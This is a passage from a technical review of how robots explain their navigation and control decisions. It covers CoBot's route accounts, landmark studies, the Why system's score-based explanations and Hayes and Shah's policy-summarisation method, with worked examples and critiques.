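Paying more attention to the game is a benefit only if the robot can safely go unsupervised. In two of the three drives, the robot entered squares it was supposedly programmed to avoid, and the explanation helped people focus on the game during those errors. This did little harm in the experiment because participants kept reporting errors, at the expense of their game when necessary. Someone supervising a heavier robot while doing a more absorbing job might not manage both.

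### Short explanations that need no conversion

That experiment compared one sentence with none, so it could not show how detailed an explanation should be. In *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*, Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter (2022) compared several types of explanation of a robot's path. They measured how well participants could predict the path after receiving an explanation, how participants divided their attention between the moving robot and a dot-tracking task, and how predictable and trustworthy participants rated the robot.

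The explanations significantly affected how well people predicted the path. Those that most reduced attention to the robot were concise and did not require "mental transformations", which are conversions readers must make before they can use the information.

People must convert many of CoBot's terms before they can use them. If someone standing in a corridor as CoBot drives towards them reads that it will turn left, they must work out that the robot's left is their right. If they read that it will turn after 12 metres, they must estimate the distance, and if they read a pair of coordinates, they need a map with a grid. "I will take the 7400 corridor" requires none of this if they know which corridor that is.

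This is a better argument for landmarks than the one the CoBot team had in 2016, when it validated its accounts by counting words and numbers and didn't test them on readers. It also shows a conflict between the two properties that Rosenthal and colleagues found helpful, fewer words and fewer conversions. In CoBot's shorter accounts, the landmark versions were longer than the versions with distances and times, so a designer may have to add words to remove the conversions.

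A concise account can also make the robot's behavior harder to predict. CoBot's shortest landmark account gives only the first and last places on the route. An office worker could read it in a few seconds but could not tell which corridor the robot would use. This is enough for someone who only wants to know that the robot is on its way to the seventh floor, but someone moving furniture through the corridors needs the route.

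### Directions for people to follow

Much of the older evidence for landmarks comes from a different task, in which people follow a route themselves. For example, Bohus, Saw and Horvitz (2014) advised combining landmarks with more concrete details after studying a robot that gave visitors directions. *FurNav* (Wilson, Schlosser and colleagues, 2023) describes the same study as finding that landmarks may be useful waypoints on longer routes. It also cites research on human directions in which landmarks made instructions clearer and helped people navigate more efficiently and reliably.

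In their own experiment, Wilson and colleagues had Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, give directions in two styles. The skeletal style listed only the movements, as in "Follow the hallway and turn right." The landmark style added an object at each decision point, as in "Follow the corridor and turn right at the TV." A program wrote the directions by filling templates from a database of rooms, corridors and turns, much as CoBot's program had.

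Seven people listened to the robot's directions and drew each route on a paper map. Each person was given directions to three destinations with landmarks and three without. On average, they reached 2.3 destinations with landmarks and 1.6 without. They rated the robot's intelligence at 3.7 when it used landmarks and 3.4 when it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.40), and the researchers calculated that they would need at least 50 participants for a proper test.

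The set-up also somewhat favoured landmarks, because the researchers had drawn the map and placed a visible object at every decision point. A real corridor may have five identical doors and nothing else. Both styles used the same three destinations, so participants had some practice before hearing the second style. Randomising which style came first reduces this problem but cannot remove it with seven people.

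The results are still useful for comparison with CoBot because the two programs use landmarks differently. CoBot's landmark accounts leave out the turns, while Furhat's directions keep them and attach an object to each. For a route with two turns, the sample directions have 17 words with landmarks and 11 without. The extra words let listeners check their position before turning, which is very useful if miscounting the corridors would lead them to the wrong room.

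A person watching a robot has less to gain from those six words. If they lose track of the route, they can look up and see where the robot is, and it will reach the room whether or not they understood the description. This difference can explain much of the apparent disagreement between the advice to add landmarks to concrete details and the finding that concise explanations best free people's attention. Wilson and colleagues cite a shopping-mall robot study that found landmarks helpful where aisles cross but recommended using them in moderation. Landmarks at crossings could also help somebody watching a robot, who is most likely to be unsure of its path there. A description could name the places where the robot might turn and skip the rest.

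Someone receiving a late parcel does not have to follow the robot's route or predict it, because the robot is already at the door. None of these experiments measured whether an account of a finished trip told people what they wanted to find out. The seven participants in the CoBot study judged whether each account was the kind they had requested, but an account can meet that standard and still leave out the reason for a delay. A direct test would ask people why the robot was late after they heard the account. CoBot's program would have failed this test at every setting because it had no template for an obstacle.

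## The Why system: explaining navigation decisions from a learned spatial model (2017)

CoBot's program worked from a route and a map, so it had no data on why the robot chose one way over another. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) presents a program, also called Why, that explains the choices themselves. A person walking with a robot can ask why it chose a move, why it did not make a different one, and how confident it is in the choice. The program builds its answers from the scores that the robot's controller, SemaFORR, computed when it chose the move.

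### Learning a building without a map

SemaFORR starts without a map of the building. Its only sensor is a laser range finder, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. It also needs the robot's exact position. In *Planning and Explanations with a Learned Spatial Model*, Epstein and Korpan (2019) used a simulator to supply the position and left position errors to future work.

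From the positions and distances, SemaFORR builds a rough model of the building as the robot travels:

| Element | How SemaFORR derives it |
|---|---|
| Region (open space) | A circle around one of the robot's past positions, reaching to the nearest obstacle |
| Exit | A point where the robot crossed the edge of a region |
| Door | An arc that joins exits lying close together |
| Trail | A past path with the unnecessary detours taken out |
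| Conveyor | A small square of floor that many trails cross |
| Skeleton | A graph that links two regions if the robot has travelled between them |

Nobody has to label places for Why's learned spatial model, whereas CoBot's landmark accounts needed a name for every room and corridor. But the model therefore contains no place names, so Why's explanations can mention the target or "somewhere new" but can't refer to a room by name, such as the kitchen.

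### Choosing a move by adding scores

At each step, SemaFORR chooses either how far to drive forward (zero means waiting) or how far to turn on the spot. It relies on small procedures called Advisors, each of which rates moves by how well they serve a single aim.

Three of these are fixed rules, which run first. Victory picks a move towards the target if nothing is in the way. AvoidWalls rules out moves that end too close to an obstacle, and NotOpposite rules out turning back to the previous heading. If several moves remain, eleven heuristics, or rules of thumb, can each score them from 0 to 10. Five are based on common sense and six use the learned model. SemaFORR adds up the scores and takes the move with the highest total, breaking ties at random.

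Korpan and colleagues give an example with four heuristics and four possible moves, in which move 4 is to drive forward 1.6 metres.

| Heuristic | Aim | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ElbowRoom | Get far away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Convey | Go to distant, much-used conveyors | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Explorer | Go to unfamiliar places | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
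| Total | | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

Move 4 wins by one point.

### From scores to a reason

To decide which heuristics to mention, Why compares each one's score for the chosen move with that heuristic's average over all the moves:

t = (score for the chosen move − heuristic's mean score) / standard deviation of the heuristic's scores

Greedy's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.69, so its t for move 4 is (10 − 3) / 4.69 = 1.49. ElbowRoom also gave move 4 a score of 10, but it rated moves 2 and 3 nearly as high, so its t is only 0.71. The values for Convey and Explorer are −0.34 and −0.78. Fixed thresholds then turn each value into a phrase:

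| Value of t | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | "really want" |
| Above 0.75, up to 1.5 | "want" |
| Above −0.75, up to 0.75 | None: the answer omits this heuristic |
| Above −1.5, up to −0.75 | "don't want" |
| −1.5 or below | "really don't want" |

Only Greedy and Explorer pass the filter. The template puts Explorer's objection first, then the decision, then Greedy's reason: "Although I don't want to go somewhere I've been ..."

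This answer is true, but it leaves out what made the decision close. The main support for the runner-up, move 3, came from Convey, which scored it 10 and the chosen move, move 4, only 2. The answer does mention Explorer's lower score for move 4, although Explorer's scores for the two moves differed by only one point. It also omits ElbowRoom, without whose scores the two moves would have tied at 12 and SemaFORR would have picked one at random. The filter measures how far the chosen move stands out from the average, but the outcome depended on its lead over the runner-up.

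The wording also depends on how many moves remain after the rules are applied. With four moves, this formula cannot give a t above 1.5, so "really want" never appears, however much the scores differ. With two moves, any heuristic that scores them differently has a t of 0.71 or −0.71, and the filter removes it. The robot would then have no reasons to give, and Korpan and colleagues provide no wording for that case.

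### Comparing alternatives and expressing confidence

When someone asks why the robot did not make a different move, the program subtracts each heuristic's t for that move from its t for the chosen one. It mentions the heuristics whose two values differ by more than 1. For move 2, these are Greedy (1.92) and Explorer (−2.22). The program answers that the robot considered move 2 "because it would let us go somewhere new" but felt "slightly more strongly" about move 4, which brings it closer to the target. It chooses the word "slightly" through a similar comparison of the two moves' totals.

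If the person asks about move 3 instead, the differences are 1.92 for Greedy and −1.81 for Convey. The second answer would therefore include the reason missing from the first, but the person would have to know which alternative to ask about.

For the question about confidence, the program combines two measures. The first, G, is supposed to show how far the heuristics agree. If p is the chosen move's average score divided by 10, then

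G = 2p(1 − p)

A value of G near 0 counts as agreement and a value near 0.5 as conflict. The second measure, T, is the number of standard deviations by which the move's total exceeds the average total. Confidence, L, is (0.5 − G) × T.

For move 4, p is 22/40, so G is 0.495. T is 0.66 and L is about 0.003. All three fall in the lowest band of the table below, which also gives the share of heuristic decisions in each band in the researchers' tests of the system.

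| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, G | Above 0.45: "My reasons conflict" (67%) | Above 0.25, up to 0.45: "I've only got a few reasons" (30%) | Up to 0.25: "I've got many reasons" (2%) |
| Support, T | Up to 0.75: "don't really want" (2%) | Above 0.75, up to 1.5: "somewhat want" (60%) | Above 1.5: "really want" (38%) |
| Confidence, L | Up to 0.0375: "not" sure (55%) | Above 0.0375, up to 0.375: "only somewhat" sure (43%) | Above 0.375: "really" sure (2%) |

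The answer for move 4 therefore begins "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict."

Here the phrase fits, since the four scores were 10, 10, 2 and 0. But G depends only on the average score, so four scores of 5 would give almost the same result, and the robot would report a conflict among heuristics that agreed. If every heuristic scored the chosen move at 1, G would be 0.18, and the phrase would be "I've got many reasons". Epstein and Korpan later noted that a value near 0.5 can also come from middling scores, and that a value near 0 can come from uniformly low ones. They kept the formula, and their examples still use the old phrases.

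Korpan and colleagues define confidence as the robot's trust that a decision will help it reach the target. They did not check whether the robot reached its target more often after decisions it was "really sure" about. Without that check, a companion who hears "not sure" learns about the scores, but possibly nothing about the chance of getting lost.

### What the simulation measured

The researchers tested Why in a simulation of Freight, a commercial wheeled robot, on a 60 by 90 metre office floor modelled on one at Hunter College in New York. The robot travelled to 230 destinations and made 107,902 decisions, 79 percent of them by adding up heuristic scores. Why took 2.5 milliseconds on average to produce an explanation, fast enough for the robot to answer while moving.

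The program produced 156,028 different answers to the three questions, including 124,105 about alternatives and only 13 about confidence. The text scored 6.2 on the Coleman-Liau index, the reading level of an American sixth-grader (about age 11 or 12).

No people judged the answers. The readability index is calculated from the lengths of words and sentences, so it cannot detect an answer that is easy to read but confusing or unhelpful. The thresholds were also untested. The researchers looked through thousands of decisions, divided the numbers where it seemed appropriate, and called the result "ad hoc". They planned to adjust both the thresholds and the phrases after testing them on people.

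Why's text varies with the decision but not with the listener. CoBot's users could ask for a shorter account, but Why has no such setting. The closest equivalent is the 0.75 threshold, which determines how many reasons an answer contains and is the same for everyone.

Each answer also covers very little of the trip. The robot made an average of 469 decisions per destination, so a typical question would be about a single turn or short drive forward. Someone who wonders why the robot is heading for the long corridor needs a reason for the whole route.

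### Explaining a whole plan

Korpan and Epstein (2018), in *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, extended the method to routes. Their program, Why-Plan, assumes that a person who questions a route has a different objective in mind from the robot's. It plans one route for each objective and measures each route against both objectives.

In the paper's example, the robot plans to avoid crowds and the program assumes that the person wants the shortest path. The robot's route is longer by 9.6 but scores 6,729 lower on the crowd-avoiding planner's scale, where lower is better. The program again uses thresholds to turn these differences into words, producing an answer that includes "there may be a somewhat shorter way" and "I think mine is a lot less crowded." The published table of thresholds assigns "a bit" to the largest differences and "a lot" to the smallest, the opposite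 of the example. This is presumably a misprint, but the same mistake in the program would produce fluent but false answers.

The method works only if the robot and the person know the same facts and disagree about what matters. In the late parcel example, the robot knows that a cart is blocking the short corridor, but the recipient does not. If the program plans both routes with the robot's knowledge, both will use the long corridor. The robot would then use the template for identical results and tell the recipient that its route is "just as" short, without mentioning the cart. Korpan and Epstein recognised that a question could come from a difference in knowledge, and left such questions to a broader dialogue system.

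By 2019, SemaFORR could learn hallways and had 21 heuristics and three planners of its own, one favouring regions, one hallways and one conveyors. Epstein and Korpan added questions about what makes the robot's plan better, what other way there is and how sure the robot is of its plan. In one answer, the robot acknowledges a shorter way but describes its own as "a lot better at following hallways".

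Each of SemaFORR's planners calculates the cost of all three plans, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest combined cost. The explanation includes only the objective of the planner that produced the winning plan, not the reason that plan beat the other two. The researchers tested the explanations by comparing the hallway planner with an ordinary shortest-path planner, so their test did not involve this choice.

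In that test, the simulated robot visited 80 destinations on another floor, and each explanation again took a few milliseconds. Planning had made the answers about single moves more repetitive. About 81 percent of them now concerned moves chosen by the fixed rules, usually because the next point on the plan was in view. For all these moves, the program had only 13 different answers to "Why did you do that?" The answers accurately reflected how the controller chose moves, but the more interesting reasons were now in the plan, and a companion would have to know to ask about it.

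The two papers on plans report no user results and leave tests with people to future work. Korpan's doctoral dissertation, *Metareasoning, Opportunistic Exploration, and Explanations for Autonomous Indoor Navigation* (2021), which includes the explanations, describes an evaluation by simulation. Korpan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a student project, begun that year, on whether explanations help people understand robot behaviour, but no publication whose title suggests a user study of Why.

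### Which controllers this can explain

The Why system explains a decision using the same scores that SemaFORR added up to make it, so it does not have to infer a motive. If Greedy had scored the moves differently, both the choice and the explanation could have changed. The faults in the worked example come from how the system selects and words the scores, and a programmer could fix them without changing the controller.

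This works because SemaFORR was designed as a collection of reasons that each fit in a short phrase. The design did not obviously hurt its navigation. In the 2019 tests, it reached 93.9 percent of its targets, compared with 89.4 percent for a version without the learned spatial model, and took 21 percent less time. But both versions were built from named heuristics, so the comparison cannot show what a designer gives up by ruling out other kinds of controller.

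Korpan and colleagues suggest that Why could also explain a robot run by a different controller. SemaFORR would learn a model of the building while the other controller ran the robot, and Why would explain each move using whichever heuristics supported it. This would give up the method's main advantage, because those heuristics would not have chosen the move. If the other controller turned left because of a programming error, and Greedy also favoured turning left, Why would explain the turn as a move to get closer to the target. The learned model is safer as a source of descriptions. *Deliberate Exploration Supports Navigation in Unfamiliar Worlds* (Korpan and Epstein, 2020) gives the example of describing a route as a series of hallways and turns, which an observer can check against the route.

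A controller that uses a neural network can still explain its decisions in terms of named quantities. *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) describes a system in which a network estimates such quantities from camera images, including the chance that exploring in a certain direction will lead to the goal. The planner uses these estimates to choose a route, and the explanation states how they would have to change for the planner to choose differently. Such an explanation can be faithful to the planner without accounting for how the network arrived at its estimates. If a network instead maps images directly to motor commands, it has no named quantities to report, and an explainer has to infer the rule from the robot's behaviour, as Hayes and Shah's program does.

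## Hayes and Shah's question answering about robot controllers (2017)

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a program that infers a robot's policy from its recorded behaviour. The program answers three kinds of question in English: when the robot takes a certain action, why it did not take one, and what it will do in a certain kind of situation. Because the program does not read the policy from the controller, the controller can be hand-written code, a table of learned values or a neural network.

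Hayes and Shah wanted robots to be better teammates. They argue that people and robots are unlikely to share a language for intentions and plans, and that reading the control code is often a poor substitute. A co-worker may learn little from the code, particularly if the robot learned its policy statistically, and may struggle to find the part relevant to the task.

### What the program learns and what a person writes

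One of their test cases was a robot that inspects parts on a production line. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the method works.

The programmer first annotates the control code to mark which functions count as actions and which variables describe the robot's state. Each time a marked function runs, the program records the state before and after it. Unlike the entries in CoBot's logs, each record belongs to one action, so nobody has to match readings to decisions afterwards.

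The program combines these records into a graph whose nodes are states the robot has been in and whose edges are actions that took it from one state to another. The graph resembles the states and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, estimated from experience. The program needs no rewards because it describes the controller's behavior without justifying it.

A state may consist of dozens of numbers that would mean nothing to a co-worker, so a person writes a set of communicable predicates. Each is a yes-or-no test on the state, with one phrase for "true" and another for "false". For instance, "part detected" might test whether the camera software has found an object with a confidence above 0.8, and its phrases might be "I have detected a part" and "I have not detected a part".

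Suppose that the inspection robot has three predicates and that the program has recorded 100 actions:

| Feed on | Part detected | Part reachable | Times it picked up the part | Times it waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 6 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | 25 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 2 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 20 |

The table treats each row as a single state, but in real records many states would share a row because a part can lie in many positions within reach. The table leaves out two of the eight possible combinations, those where a part is reachable but not detected, because the robot in this example can judge whether a part is reachable only after the camera has found it.

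The program learns the numbers in the last two columns, while a person writes the column headings, the tests behind them and all the wording. Unlike CoBot's labels for particular rooms, a predicate such as "part detected" works on any production line with a suitable camera. But every answer that uses it depends on its threshold. If the controller accepts parts for which the camera software often reports a confidence of 0.7, and the threshold is higher than that, the program will say that the robot picks up parts it has not detected.

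### How the program finds the relevant states

The person has to phrase each question using one of a few fixed templates, such as "When do you [action]?" The program matches the question to its template and looks up the action or condition that fills the slot. It then runs one of three searches, depending on the kind of question.

To answer "When do you pick up a part?", the program searches the graph for states in which picking up a part was the robot's most frequent action. These states form a state region, which the program will describe as a group. In the table, only the first row qualifies. The program then looks for a description that fits the region and excludes the other recorded states.

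This most-frequent-action rule filters out noise. The answer omits the two occasions on which the robot waited with a reachable part in front of it. The rule also hides most of the random actions that a learning robot tries in order to improve. But a narrow majority produces the same answer as a large one. If a delivery robot gave way to people at a junction 55 times out of 100 and drove on the other 45 times, the program would answer that it gives way there, leaving out the 45 cases that a pedestrian would want to know about.

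The question "Why didn't you pick up the part?" is about only the state the robot was in at the time. The program searches nearby states for those where the robot does pick up a part, and reports how they differ from that state. Suppose the feed is on and the camera has detected a part beyond the arm's reach. The closest state where the robot picks up a part differs only in the third column, so the answer would be something like "I didn't pick up the part because the part is not reachable."

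Restricting the search to nearby states keeps the answer relevant. If the program compared the current state with a distant one, it might also list differences in arm position and part type, even if neither affected the decision.

Hayes and Shah's program compares two situations with respect to one action, whereas the Why navigator compared two moves in one situation. From the program's answer, a co-worker can learn what would have to change for the robot to act, which is more useful for getting a production line moving than a list of the robot's aims. The program also requires no scores from inside the controller. But it cannot explain why the controller depends on that condition. A worker who hears that the part is not reachable can guess the reason, but would not understand why a condition such as "the part is on the left half of the belt" matters.

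The question "What will you do when the feed is on?" gives a situation and asks for the robot's actions. The program translates the phrase describing the situation into predicates, collects the recorded states that satisfy them, and finds the most frequent action in each state. It then groups the states by action and describes each group. For the first three rows of the table, the answer would be roughly "I pick up the part when it is reachable, and I wait when it is not."

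A broad question can require a very long answer, so the program limits the number of clauses and declines to summarise the behaviour if the description exceeds that limit. The person can then ask about a narrower situation. This is a sensible precaution, but a crude way to control detail. The person receives either the full rule or none of it, whereas CoBot's listeners could ask for a general picture of a long trip. An answer such as "I usually wait" would be short and, for the example robot, right 60 percent of the time.

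In the parcel example, the program could answer "When do you take the long corridor?" only if it had a predicate for a blocked corridor and at least one recorded trip, real or simulated, on which something such as a cart blocked it. Without such a trip, the program has no states from which to build the answer.

### Turning a set of states into a short rule

The simplest way to describe a region is to list every combination of predicates in it. Six predicates allow up to 64 combinations, so Hayes and Shah shorten the list with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a 1950s method for simplifying logical expressions.

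Suppose a robot acts when predicates A and B are both true, and also when A is true and B is false. The literal description is "(A and B) or (A and not B)". Because B does not affect whether the robot acts, the description reduces to "A".

The algorithm writes each combination as a string of ones and zeros, finds two strings that differ in exactly one position, and merges them by replacing the differing digit with a dash. It repeats this until no more strings can be merged, then picks the smallest set of merged strings that covers every case in the region.

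The inspection robot waits in five of the six recorded combinations. In the order feed, detected, reachable, these are 110, 100, 011, 010 and 000. The algorithm can shorten them as follows:

1. 110 and 100 differ only in the second position, so they merge into 1-0. In the same way, 010 and 000 merge into 0-0.
2. These two strings differ only in the first position, so they merge into --0, which means "the part is not reachable".
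3. This leaves 011, where a reachable part is in front of the robot but the feed is off. The four strings that begin with 0 merge into 0--, which means "the feed is off". One of the four, 001, never occurred, and the algorithm uses it only to make the rule shorter.

The result is "I wait when the part is not reachable or the feed is off." It replaces five combinations with two clauses and is correct for every row of the table.

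A rule in disjunctive normal form consists of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of one or more conditions joined by "and". This form suits a template program because the program can look up a phrase for each condition and insert "and" or "or" between the phrases. Hayes and Shah considered the form ideal for their purpose.

### How a condition can disappear

The third step used a combination the robot had never been in. Circuit designers call this a "don't-care" case. If an input can never occur, the circuit's output for it is irrelevant, so the designer can choose whichever output gives the simpler circuit. Cook's *Minimizing boolean expressions* describes a Python module that follows this convention. Given only a list of combinations where a rule holds and a list of those where it does not, the module treats all others as don't-care cases.

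Hayes and Shah's Algorithm 1, which produces the descriptions, separates the states in the region from the other observed states. Combinations that the robot never experienced belong to neither group, so the minimiser can use them. The consequences described here are inferred from the algorithm, and Hayes and Shah do not report them.

In the example, the robot picks up a part only in 111, when all three predicates are true. The combination 101, a reachable part that the camera has not detected, never occurs, so the algorithm can merge it with 111 to get 1-1. The answer becomes "I pick up the part when the feed is on and the part is reachable," which omits the condition "part detected" even though the controller checks it every time. If the algorithm had counted 101 as a case in which the robot does not pick up the part, it could not have merged anything, and the answer would have included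 all three conditions.

The shorter rule is correct as long as every reachable part is also detected, but it could mislead someone looking for a fault. If dirt on the lens stops the camera from detecting a part, the robot will not classify the part as reachable either. A co-worker who knew only the shorter rule would conclude that the part was too far away and might move it closer instead of cleaning the lens.

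Gaps in the recording can have worse effects. Suppose the feed was on throughout the recording, so the program has only the first three rows of the table. "Part reachable" is then enough to separate the first row from the other two, and the answer shrinks to "I pick up the part when it is reachable." This is false whenever the feed is off. Checking the answer against the records would not reveal the error, because they contain no state with the feed off.

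The predicates can also include facts that the controller ignores. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the feed is running, and the lamp has its own predicate. "The feed is on and the part is reachable" and "the lamp is on and the part is reachable" fit the records equally well and have the same number of conditions, so the algorithm cannot determine which one reflects the controller's logic. A worker given the lamp version might replace a dead bulb to get the robot to act, which would not work.

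The Why navigator avoids this problem because it takes its reasons from the controller's scores. Hayes and Shah's program finds conditions that correlate with an action, which is a weaker basis for saying "because". A developer can reduce the risk by deliberately recording the robot in unusual situations, such as with the feed off or the lamp unplugged.

### Three controllers

Hayes and Shah applied the program to three controllers of different kinds:

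| Test case | Controller | Predicates | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries on a 4×4 grid | Reinforcement learner with a table of values | 9 | 512 |
| CartPole | Neural network | 10 | 1,024 |
| Inspection line | Hand-written code | 6 | 64 |

The delivery robot learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and stored a value for each action in each state in a table. The explanation program observed 250 of the robot's actions. Even if each had started from a different combination of predicates, at least 262 of the 512 combinations would have had no recorded action. Many of these were presumably impossible, since a robot cannot be in two places at once, but the program cannot distinguish impossible combinations from those that did not occur while it was observing.

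CartPole is a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The predicates have to divide these continuous quantities into yes-or-no categories, such as whether the pole is leaning to the right.

The inspection line is the easiest case to check because anyone who can read the code can compare the answer with the rule. In the delivery task, they can do a similar check for each state using the table of values, but it takes more effort. The neural network in CartPole has no readable rule to compare the answer with.

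Hayes and Shah compared the generated summaries with ones written by an expert. For CartPole, the generated summary included conditions that the expert had left out. It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether this was a fault. The network may really have behaved differently under those conditions, in which case the expert had either missed the difference or considered it too minor to mention. But the conditions could also have been artifacts of the states that happened to be recorded. A controller that balances the pole well rarely lets it lean far, so a recording of its normal operation contains few examples of what it does in an emergency.

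Starting the simulator in pairs of states that differ only in the disputed condition could show whether that condition changes the network's choice of action. Comparing the text with an expert's summary is better suited to testing whether the answer sounds like something a person would say. Experts leave out exceptions to keep a summary short, and an explanation that did the same could be easier to read but less faithful.

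### Descriptions that cover too much or too little

CartPole also shows why a perfect description may not exist for a given set of predicates. Suppose there are only two, "the pole is leaning right" and "the pole is swinging right", and the network weighs the size of the lean against the speed of the swing. It pushes right when both predicates are true and left when both are false. But if the pole is leaning right and swinging back to the left, the direction of the push depends on how far the pole is leaning and how fast it is swinging, which the predicates don't specify.

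For example, the recording might include 100 such states, with the network pushing right in 60 and left in 40. A description of when it pushes right must then either include this combination and be wrong about 40 states, or exclude it and miss 60.

Hayes and Shah define separate error rates for overstatement, which measures how far a description covers states outside the region, and understatement, which measures how far it misses states inside the region. The distinction is useful because the two mistakes can have very different consequences. If someone asks when a robot arm will move, a description that overstates makes them stay clear more often than necessary, while one that understates could lead them to reach in at the wrong moment. If they ask when it is safe to approach, overstatement is the more dangerous mistake.

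With these rates, a program could give a short approximate answer and state how accurate it is. It could report, for example, that the network pushes right when the pole is leaning right, and that this is wrong in a certain share of the recorded states. Someone who wanted a more accurate answer could then ask for a longer one. When the full description was long, this would have been better than declining to answer.

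However, Hayes and Shah do not tabulate either rate for their three test cases, so readers can compare the generated sentences with the expert's but can't tell how many states each sentence describes wrongly. The rates would also miss errors that occur only under conditions absent from the recordings. In the example where the feed was on throughout the recording, the rule "I pick up the part when it is reachable" has an overstatement of zero on the recorded states, although it is wrong whenever the feed is off and a part is within reach. To detect this error, a developer would have to calculate the rates on new recordings, made under conditions not covered by those the program used to build its answer.

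### A planted fault on the inspection line

To show how the program could help with troubleshooting, Hayes and Shah put a part out of the robot's reach during the inspection task. A person standing nearby would see only that the robot does not pick up the part, and a stopped feed or a failed camera would look much the same. The program's answer to a "Why didn't you…?" question identifies reach as the missing condition, so the person can move the part without reading the code.

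This example shows the purpose of the nearby-state search. If the program has data from the robot working normally in a similar state, it can report the difference without a list of possible faults, which a conventional troubleshooting guide would need.

It also needs a predicate for the difference. Without one for reach, the program would have described the state with the distant part the same way as the states in which the robot picked parts up, and it would have had nothing to report. The researchers knew what the fault would be and had a suitable predicate in place. Their demonstration shows that the program can find a fault when its vocabulary includes the cause. How often the vocabulary would include the cause of a fault nobody planned depends on how well the person who wrote the predicates anticipated what could go wrong.

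A fault in the controller is different from a fault in the surroundings. Suppose that a programming error makes the robot skip every part on the left half of the belt. The program has no information about what the robot is supposed to do, so it would learn the error as part of the policy. If a predicate distinguishes the two halves of the belt, the answer to "When do you pick up a part?" would include "when the part is on the right". Someone who knows that the robot should handle both sides would notice the mistake. A log of a single skipped part would not show that the robot always skips parts in that area. The strongest argument for explaining policies as well as individual events may be that people can then compare what the robot does in general with what they expected.

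### More predicates, higher cost

Adding a predicate makes some faults easier to find, but it also makes the logic harder to simplify. Each one doubles the number of possible combinations. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which uses the same minimisation method for teams of robots, give its worst-case cost as growing in proportion to

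3ⁿ / ln n

where n is the number of predicates. The formula gives about 400 for the six predicates of the inspection line and about 26,000 for the ten of CartPole. For 20 predicates it gives 1.2 billion, and for 32 it gives more than 500 trillion. The actual cost is often far lower, but a household robot that has to talk about rooms, objects and people could easily need more than 32 predicates.

In their survey *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) judge that Hayes and Shah's method suits small problems but that the list of predicates becomes too large for bigger ones. Faster minimisation methods, which accept a rule slightly longer than the shortest possible one, would reduce the computing time, but somebody would still have to write and test all the predicates.

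Boggess and colleagues reduce the computation by using knowledge of the domain to select a subset of predicates for each question before minimising. For example, to explain when two robots complete a task together, their program selects predicates for whether those robots take part and which other tasks might have to come first. This is reasonable for a search-and-rescue exercise with a fixed list of tasks, but it leaves some of the diagnosis to the designer. A predicate that the designer considered irrelevant can't appear in the answer, even if it is the cause.

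Later work still depends on hand-written predicates. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its method needs well-defined predicates for larger problems. Neural networks have made controllers more capable, but they haven't made it clearer which yes-or-no facts a person would want to hear about. A designer has to choose facts precise enough to separate the states in which the robot behaves differently, yet familiar enough to use in a sentence. In CartPole, "the pole is leaning right" is familiar but too coarse. A predicate like "the angle plus half the angular speed is positive" might match the network's behaviour much better, but would need its own explanation.

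### The claim about non-experts

Hayes and Shah state in their abstract that the system facilitates "fault diagnosis by non-experts", but they did not test this with a user study. Their evidence is the generated answers, the comparison with an expert's summaries and the planted fault, which they diagnosed with their own program. This shows that the program can produce an answer containing the cause of a fault. A non-expert would also have to choose the right question, understand the answer and know what to do about it.

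The fixed question forms may be an obstacle at the first of these stages. Someone who sees the robot standing still is likely to ask "What's wrong?" or "Are you stuck?", and neither fits a template. They would have to recognise the problem as an action the robot did not take and name that action in the program's terms.

A later study gives some idea of how well the three forms match what people want to know. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written descriptions of robots doing housework, collected 1,893 questions for the robots, and asked the participants to rate how important it was that a robot could answer each of their own questions. Questions about what the robot would do in hypothetical situations were among the highest rated of the 12 categories, which supports Hayes and Shah's decision to include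 "What will you do when…?" "Why" questions had the second-lowest average rating.

Questions about the details of how the robot had carried out its task were the most common, at 21.4 percent. People with little experience of robots asked a larger share of their questions about simple facts, such as what the robot had done. Hayes and Shah's program had recorded the states and actions needed to answer some of these questions, but it had no template for them. The dataset is about household robots, and production workers may have other priorities. Even so, it suggests that the non-experts Hayes and Shah had in mind would often want an account of a particular run, like those CoBot produced, before asking about the policy.

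The choice of disjunctive normal form also rested on judgement. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) treated how best to present such rules to people as an open question, and compared logical forms for explaining decisions in highway driving, emergency triage and a simple hand game.

Even the shortest logical rule can make a long sentence, which is probably hard to follow. A rule with four clauses of three conditions each has twelve conditions, and a listener has to remember which ones belong together. "I move left when A and B or C and D" is ambiguous in speech unless the speaker pauses in the right place. In *Why? Why not? When?* (2021), Mishra, Soni and colleagues gave answers from Hayes and Shah's method to ten students who were new to reinforcement learning, and some of the students gave up on the answers because they were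 too wordy.

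## User tests and extensions of question answering about policies (2019–2025)

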